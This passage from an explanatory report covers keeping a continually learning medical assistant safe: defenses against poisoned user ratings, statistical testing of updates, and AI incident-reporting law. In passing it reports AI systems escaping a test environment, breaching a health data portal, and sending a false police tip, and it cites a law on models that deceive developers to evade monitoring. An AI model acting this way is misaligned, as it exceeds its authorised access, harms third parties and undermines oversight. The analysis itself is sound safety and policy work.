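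Hu and Duan, who proved that no guarantee is possible against some frequent attacks, also offer a defense against infrequent ones. It compares the two most recent changes to the weights, cancelling the effect of everything earlier. If the result is unusually large, the system discards both updates, because it can't tell which one was poisoned. With K poisoned updates out of T, the proven limit on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, so the limit shrinks toward zero if the attacks stop and clean updates continue. In tests on image classifiers with 10 of 100 updates poisoned, the method found every attack.

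The proof assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only the labels, and one true relationship that never changes. For a medical assistant, the last assumption would mean that the right advice never changes. The full method also stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights. For 7 billion weights, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ numbers, far more than any developer could store. Approximations reduce this to a small multiple of p, but the theorem doesn't cover them. So both papers help us understand which defenses could work, but a developer can't yet use either to certify a chatbot.

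### Testing a new checkpoint on some of the users

Once the developer has repaired the feedback and trained a new checkpoint, it needs a rule for deciding whether to release that checkpoint. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the checkpoint to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from a very bad update. If the new checkpoint gave the harmful advice at ten times the baseline rate, there would be one case a day in the first stage, compared with 100 in a full release.

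A staged rollout is too slow to catch the 50% rise in the example. If 10% of users got the update, evidence would accumulate a tenth as fast, and the e-process would take about seven weeks to raise an alarm. By then, the assistant would have gone through almost 50 more daily updates.

Users who switch between versions make the comparison even weaker. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Using the new checkpoint on a phone and the old one on a laptop has a similar effect. If 10% of each group's conversations go to the other version, true rates of 10 and 15 cases per million would appear as 10.5 and 14.5.

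### Proving that an update isn't worse

A developer might release any update that shows no statistically significant harm in testing. This rule rewards weak tests, because a test with fewer questions is less likely to detect harm. Suppose the reference model gives harmful advice in 1% of test answers, the developer tolerates up to 1.5%, and an update has raised the true rate to 2%. With 1,000 answers from each model, the update would pass about 77% of the time.

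A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that an update is acceptable before releasing it. The developer chooses a margin, the largest decline it will accept, and releases the update only if the highest plausible decline is below that margin. In the same example, the bad update would pass about once in 200 tries.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared the two rules in simulations of an update that was slightly worse than the limit for one of 32 groups of users and better for the rest. The update passed a check for significant harm in 99.7% of trials and a non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The developer doesn't need a stricter threshold for each group when testing many, because the update has to pass for all of them.

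The drawback is that good updates often fail too. With 1,000 answers per model, an update that changed nothing would pass the test in the example only about 30% of the time. If p is the rate of harmful answers and m the margin, an 80% chance of passing takes about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

answers from each model. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, that is 4,900. If the update has to pass ten independent tests of this size, its chance of passing them all is only 11%. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real images of digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data. For a harm like this one, keeping the old model by default is the right choice, but the developer will have to pay for larger tests if it wants to release anything.

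Drug regulators have a sensible rule for choosing the margin, described in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. They set one limit that preserves part of the existing drug's proven benefit, typically at least half, and another at the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable, then use the stricter of the two. Suppose safety training had reduced the invented assistant's harm from 30 to 10 per million. Preserving half of that benefit would allow 20 per million, but if doctors would accept no more than 12, the limit is 12.

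On questions about stopping a medicine, 12 per million corresponds to a failure rate of 1.2%, so the margin is 0.2 percentage points and each model has to give about 31,000 answers. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to choose a wider margin. According to the same article, some drug researchers may do this to avoid the cost of huge trials.

### Using the same test again and again

Using one test set to choose many updates is a weak form of training on it, and can let bad updates through. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible, using the results on one test set of 100 cases to choose the next change. With an ordinary significance threshold, 75% of the time the developer approved at least one inferior version that had seemed better on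 the test data.

One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, and to use stricter thresholds that account for every sequence of passes and failures. This kept the chance of approving any inferior version to the intended 10%. In a second simulation with mostly good updates, a simple correction approved about two of 15, while the best proposed method approved 5.5.

Choosing the best of several candidates causes a similar error even without repeated tests. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that when developers of ordinary prediction models accepted any update with a better validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on new data. Among updates that gained half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Using separate data to choose and to judge each update, and requiring a clear gain, reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less.

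New questions for every update avoid overfitting to one test, but the chance of a wrong approval still accumulates, as false alarms do when a developer repeats a significance test every day. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, solve this by giving each update a smaller share of a fixed lifetime risk δ. Leaving out a small reserve, the share for update r is

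δᵣ = 6δ/(π²r²),

and the shares add up to δ however many updates there are. With a lifetime risk of 1% and the margin of 0.2 points, the first update would need about 56,000 answers from each model and the 365th about 190,000. That is a modest increase for a year of protection.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two AI systems that analyze data, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing the updates. One system judged whether two drug products were equivalent, and the other whether to launch a product feature. The limit on false positive decisions was 5%. The false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation, but stayed at or below 4.5% with it. However, the researchers could simulate unlimited data for which they knew the right decision. A medical assistant needs new questions and a reliable way to judge the answers, which cost much more.

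### How small declines add up

All of these tests, like Cursor's check, can miss a gradual decline if the developer compares each update only with the one before. If every update made the harmful medical advice 1% more common, detecting the change in a single update would take about 12 million answers from each model, so each update would look fine.

| Update | Rise since the previous update | Rise since the reference model | Cases per million |
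|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10.1 |
| 19 | 1% | 21% | 12.1 |
| 41 | 1% | 50% | 15.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 170% | 27.0 |

If each update makes a harm 1% more common, the harm is 2.7 times as common after 100 updates (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7). If the rate in the frozen reference model is 10 per million, comparing each update with that model shows the rate passing the limit of 12 per million at the 19th update.

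Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and drug C is slightly worse than B, C may be worse than A by more than the margin even though every trial succeeded. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin on the original placebo trials as well as the latest comparison.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. They measured the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. Each proposed update made one measure slightly worse and the other slightly better, in a pattern that made both decline over time. When they tested each update only against the version in use, the first measure fell from 79%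 to 72%, and the second fell by about as much. When they required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, both stayed at about 78%.

But a fixed reference is not enough by itself. In another simulation the first model was weak, and updates at first improved it, then alternated between making it worse and better. When Feng and colleagues tested updates only against the first model, the software lost much of what it had gained and ended at 75% on both measures. It ended at 80% when they tested against all the approved versions. For an assistant that updates daily, a practical compromise is to compare each checkpoint with both the frozen reference and the best version approved since.

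These methods assume that the world stays fairly stable. When the simulated conditions changed so much that the better model kept changing, the careful policy ended at 63%, while never updating ended at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of the earlier error guarantees. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to automatic rules. A chatbot that changes every day probably needs one much more often.

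Regulators already use parts of this approach. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved in advance. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original version's targets and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

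*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator compares a model retrained on new data with the last registered version, and treats the change as major if performance differs significantly. This prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed between registrations, but a small test can make a large change look minor. China doesn't allow medical devices to learn while in use, and *AEGIS* reports that medical AI products on the market are generally locked. Medicine therefore has good methods for approving updates but little experience of approving them daily.

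### What to show before learning resumes

People outside the training team should check the following before the developer of the invented assistant turns learning back on:

1. The restored checkpoint is safe. Reviewers should again be confirming about 9 cases a day. If that is the true average, it will take about two and a half weeks to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 12 per million.
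2. The repair works. Retraining from the sound checkpoint with the old feedback and reward should bring the harm back, and retraining with the repaired version should not. If the harm doesn't return in the first case, its absence in the second proves nothing.
3. The queue is clean. Staff have decided what to do with every rating collected since the rise began, including those that arrived during the pause.
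4. The new defenses would have stopped this incident. The developer can run the ratings from days 41 to 70 through them, and also run an ordinary month to see how many honest ratings they discard.
5. The first new checkpoint is no worse than the reference model by the agreed margin, on questions that nobody used during the diagnosis or repair.
6. Staff can roll back quickly, and have practiced doing so.

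Sometimes the developer will never find the cause, and so will meet every condition except the second. It could then resume without any feedback about medicines and update the model weekly instead of daily, which would give it seven times as long to find problems in each checkpoint. The medical tests would still be necessary, since Usama and Qadir's results show how easily training on one subject changes answers on another. The assistant would no longer learn about stopping medicines from its users, but it was learning little from them because it received only 20 honest ratings a day on the subject.

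## Reporting harms to authorities, customers and the public

The developer of the hypothetical assistant may need weeks to find out why harmful medical advice became more common, but most laws on reporting such harms allow between 1 and 30 days. The laws that apply depend mainly on what the developer sells the assistant for and how powerful its model is, so an injury that must be reported within days for one product can be exempt from reporting for another.

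### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places many of its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and exam grading, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

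Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because of the word "indirectly", the definition covers harm from bad advice, such as when a user stops taking their tablets because an AI system told them to. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) counts a stay in hospital as serious harm to health.

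*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

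It is less clear whether anyone has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The starting date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The postponed part includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 73. The duty to report has therefore applied since August 2026 to a category that doesn't legally exist yet. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until the category exists.

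Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify whether 365 small updates to a model's weights amount to a significant change in design. Regulators who judge each update separately, like developers who test each update only against the one before, could miss the cumulative change and leave a system exempt for years while its model becomes a very different one.

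The report normally goes to the national authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the same company made both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the report goes to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead. There are exceptions to this, including for medical devices.

### Feedback loops, poisoning and planned changes

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to remain accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Two of its paragraphs directly concern systems that learn from users, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows.

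Paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove or minimize the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later inputs. The invented assistant would create one if good ratings for its harmful advice made that advice more common. A regulator could take "biased" to mean any systematic error, or only unfair treatment of some group, and bad advice about tablets may be biased only in the first sense.

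Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a company might argue that someone with an ordinary account is authorized to rate answers. That argument seems weak to me on a plain reading, since permission to rate an answer isn't permission to corrupt the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. Article 15 is among the postponed rules.

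The Act also covers updates that are too frequent for regulators to approve individually. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes* adds that the assessment must have covered the planned changes.

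Neither text specifies how exact the plan must be. A developer can't list the model's future weights, but it can state which feedback it will use, which tests each checkpoint must pass and how far performance may fall. Suppose the plan for a high-risk version of the invented assistant allows at most 12 harmful answers per million. A rise to 15 would be outside the plan, and the developer might need a new assessment even though it never decided to change the assistant's advice.

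Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems for as long as they are in use. Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) gives the original wording, which requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze performance data. The 2026 regulation replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

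The same regulation may make some of this monitoring easier. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as health information, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could affect people's health or safety. This applies particularly to systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The permission requires strict safeguards and covers only work on bias, so it doesn't allow a developer to keep every medical conversation.

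### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice or show another way that they comply.

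The code replaces "undue delay" with fixed time limits that match those in Article 73, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Under the code, the first report should be followed by an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The EU has not yet fully defined which incidents count as serious. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for models covered by Article 55 of the AI Act but left some of the criteria unspecified. The draft guidance doesn't supply them, because it covers Article 73 and not Article 55, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

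Companies have already had to apply the unclear reporting criteria. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

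### California, New York and federal law

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights without permission, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
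- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

None of these covers a user who is hospitalised after stopping epilepsy tablets on the hypothetical assistant's advice. The law also requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a "substantially modified" frontier model, which raises the question of how many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

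New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on the largest developers. They have only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Federal law could override both. Gailmard and colleagues recount that a large federal bill in 2025 initially included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was later dropped. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these deadlines stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside. Developers should check that the deadlines still apply before relying on them.

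### Medical devices

The rules for medical devices are older and in some ways stricter. Part 803 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that injured nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that led, "might have led or might lead" to death or a serious decline in health. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it. To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act leaves most incidents involving medical devices to these rules and requires separate reports only for infringements of fundamental rights.

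These rules apply only if the assistant is a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. An assistant sold to help patients decide which medicines to take probably is one, but probably not a general assistant that answers some questions about medicines.

A US manufacturer that wants its device to keep learning can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Fibresolve, the lung disease software mentioned earlier, used one. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. Under FDA guidance, the changes should be specific enough to test, so a plan to "learn from users' ratings" would be too vague. A manufacturer with an approved plan still has a duty to report injuries.

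The table below also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software, which could matter if somebody manipulated the assistant's ratings.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or AI Office | Applies, but the high-risk category starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
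| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Took effect January 2026 |
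| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | Due to begin January 2027 |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | In force |
| EU device rules | Manufacturers | Serious harm that happened or might have | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a public health threat | National device authority | In force |
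| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting began September 2026 |

### The deadline comes before the diagnosis

Suppose the rate of harmful advice starts to rise on day 41 and the CUSUM raises an alarm on day 46. On day 52, a hospital doctor writes to the developer about a patient who stopped taking epilepsy tablets and then had severe seizures. The developer finds the conversation in which the assistant told the patient to stop taking them. If Article 73 or the code applies, the developer has until day 67 to report, or day 62 if the patient has died. The retraining experiments that might explain why the assistant gave this advice could easily run until day 85.

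The developer doesn't have to wait for those experiments before reporting, because Article 73 requires only a likely link between the assistant and the injury. A doctor can often judge that from one conversation and the patient's records. The link holds whether drift, a reward fault or manipulation changed the assistant, so it is a mistake for a developer to withhold the report because it may have been attacked.

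Manipulation could add a second deadline. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It is unsettled whether false ratings from ordinary accounts exploit a "vulnerability" in this sense, and unclear when a developer becomes aware of an attack if it can only estimate the odds that one happened. It would be odd to call the developer aware at odds of 1:2, as in the earlier example, but hard to deny it at 40:1.

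Under Article 73, the developer must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A routine daily update changes the same evidence, although it isn't an investigation. The developer should save the current checkpoint, send the authorities a short notice and then roll back, all on the same day if possible. It doesn't need their permission to roll back, so it has no reason to leave a dangerous checkpoint in use while it waits for a reply.

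The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep relevant data and documents. An order on day 75 could come too late to save conversations from day 41 unless staff had already suspended automatic deletion.

### Which facts trigger a report

The answers below are my reading of how the laws in the table apply to three versions of the invented assistant, assuming nobody has manipulated it.

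| What the developer learns | General assistant on a smaller model | General assistant on a model with systemic risk | Medical device in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers rise from 10 to 15 per million | No report required | Probably none | Possibly a trend report |
| The assistant tells a user to stop insulin, but a pharmacist intervenes | No report required | Probably none | Report required |
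| A user goes to hospital after following the advice | No report required | Probably within 15 days | Within 10 or 15 days |
| A user dies after following the advice | No report required | Probably within 10 days | Within 10 days |

The first column is the most troubling because a general assistant with a million conversations a day could contribute to a death without triggering any of these duties. Its purpose isn't on the high-risk list, and its model isn't powerful enough to be covered. Other laws, such as those on consumer products, might still apply.

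Where a reporting duty applies, the developer would have to report each serious injury it learns about, even if the injury rate has not risen. Under the invented figures used earlier, the baseline rate alone leads to about 22 serious injuries a year. A company that reports injuries only when a statistical monitor raises an alarm would fail to report them.

### A statistical signal without a victim

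The developer may be almost certain that somebody has come to serious harm without knowing who. On the earlier assumptions that 30% of people follow the advice and 2% of those come to serious harm, the expected number of injuries among the 450 people who receive it in 30 days is

450 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 2.7,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.7), or 93%. If only a fifth of injuries become known within a month, the chance that the developer has heard of any is at most about 42%.

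I doubt that the estimate alone would trigger Article 73, because the 93% depends entirely on the two assumed percentages, and an authority can't investigate an injury that has only been estimated. But one could reasonably argue that the estimate should count as awareness of a serious incident. Article 3(49) requires that a person came to harm, and it doesn't require the provider to know who. If the deadline starts only when a victim comes forward, a company can also gain time by not looking for victims.

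A provider of a high-risk system might have to tell the authorities anyway. Article 20 of the AI Act, one of the postponed rules, requires it to inform them immediately when it learns that the system presents a risk to people's health or safety. This duty fits a statistical signal much better, because a system can present a risk without having harmed anyone.

Device regulators deal with the problem more directly. EU manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could make the device's risks unacceptable compared with its benefits. They must choose the statistical method and observation period in advance. The FDA's five-day rule states that a manufacturer may learn from a trend analysis that it has to act. A CUSUM with a written threshold would suit both rules. AI laws could borrow this approach by adding a separate,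 less urgent reporting category for trends.

### What a first report should contain

An incomplete report is useful if it separates what the developer knows from what it suspects. For the invented assistant, it might read:

> On day 52, the company learned that a user had gone to hospital with seizures after the assistant advised stopping a prescribed epilepsy medicine without seeing a doctor. Staff have read the conversation and consider it reasonably likely that the advice contributed. The answer came from the checkpoint released on day 48. Since about day 41, reviewers have confirmed an average of 13.5 cases of similar advice a day, up from 9. Allowing for missed cases, the company estimates that the rate has risen from 10 to 15 per million conversations. It does not know of any other injuries, but expects that some users have not reported theirs. The company does not know why the rate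 rose, and is checking for changes in its reviewers, its users, the reward and the ratings. Some ratings came from new accounts. Staff have excluded these from training as a precaution, but have not concluded that they were manipulated. Training has stopped, and staff have saved the current checkpoint, its training records and the relevant conversations. Today the company will return users to the checkpoint from day 33. It will send its next report by day 66.

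The company's lawyers and press office will be most reluctant to approve the third paragraph, and may prefer to leave it out or blame an attack. If the company blames an attack and later finds a reward fault, it will have led the authority to pursue the wrong people and made its next report less believable.

Companies also worry that a report will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not such an admission, though the law firm act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. FDA rules contain a similar assurance, but neither assurance prevents an injured person from suing.

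### Telling customers and users

Suppose a hospital has built a patient service on the invented assistant. The hospital needs to know about harms quickly, because its doctors can contact patients and the developer usually can't. The hospital may also learn of an injury first. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (an organization that uses the system in its work) becomes aware. If the hospital takes 12 days to pass on a complaint, the developer might have only three left to report it. Their contract should require each to tell the other about suspected injuries within a day, and the developer should tell the hospital which checkpoints are affected.

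Article 73 doesn't require the provider to notify the people who received the advice, but for the invented assistant this is the most useful notice. The developer should message everyone whose conversation reviewers have confirmed as harmful, and consider also messaging all users who asked about stopping a medicine, since the classifier misses some cases. Doctors should write these messages, because one that only withdraws the advice could lead people to restart a full dose suddenly, which can also cause injuries with some drugs.

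The public notice can come a little later, but it should give the dates, the kind of advice involved, the estimated number of people affected and what they should do. Describing the incident only as "an issue affecting a very small number of conversations" would be accurate but would give those people almost no useful information.

### Two late notices in 2026

An incident in 2026 shows why delay matters, although it didn't arise from a system learning in use. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal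 couldn't check what the agent had done or warn anyone affected.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. If an officer had believed the tip, an innocent person might have spent those two months under suspicion.

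Part of the delay in Philadelphia came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a harm doesn't shorten that part of the delay, and may discourage the company from looking. This is the strongest reason to combine reporting deadlines with a duty to monitor, as the AI Act does in Article 72. For the invented assistant, if the rise went unnoticed for three months, about 450 more people would receive the harmful advice than at the baseline rate.

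### Whether to report near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as when the invented assistant tells someone to stop taking insulin and a pharmacist steps in. The false tip in Philadelphia was arguably a near miss too. Most of the AI laws above don't require companies to report near misses. However, California's rule on deceptive models applies even if no one is injured, and under the EU's code of practice, a company reporting a serious incident should include related data on near misses.

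Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than serious injuries. With the invented figures, there are about 167 harmful answers for every serious injury. Using the e-process described earlier, an authority that learned of every injury immediately, but only of injuries, would need about two years to detect the rise from 10 to 15 per million. The developer, which counts confirmed harmful answers, needs about five days. Reports would also let other developers check their own assistants for the same fault. Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring AI systems.

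Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. According to Gailmard and colleagues' table of reporting systems, US pilots and air traffic controllers must report near midair collisions, while a separate voluntary system covers other safety problems. Gailmard and colleagues also point out that reports can show that a feared harm is less common than expected, which might spare developers some unnecessary rules.

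The obvious objection is the number of reports. If the invented assistant's developer reported every harmful answer separately, it would send 5,475 reports a year about this one harm, and over a million if there were 200 harms of the same frequency. The US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, and could have read only a small fraction of those reports. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that their narrow list of required reports could expand later, as the FDA's Sentinel monitoring program did.

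Liability may discourage companies from recording near misses, because an injured user's lawyer can later use the records to show that the company knew about the danger. Protection from lawsuits would encourage honest reports, but blanket protection would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its carelessness. A reasonable compromise is to bar the use of reports as evidence in court while leaving companies liable for what they did, and to give no protection to companies that conceal incidents.

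Reports could also help attackers. A public account of how 20 ratings a day changed the assistant's advice would show others how to repeat the attack. The authority should get the number and timing of the ratings in confidence, and the public version can leave them out until developers have fixed the weakness. Complete secrecy would also be harmful, because other developers can't defend against an attack they haven't heard of. Gailmard and colleagues report that a US government pilot program warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their computer systems, which led to fixes for over 3 million vulnerabilities.

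I think wider reporting makes sense if developers report most near misses as monthly totals. The invented assistant's developer could report the number of harmful answers at each severity level, the number of conversations, the checkpoints in use and any change in how it measures harm. It would write individual reports only for new kinds of failure and for the most dangerous cases, such as those involving insulin. Regulators would have to avoid punishing a company for reporting the highest total, since its reviewers may be the best at finding harmful answers.
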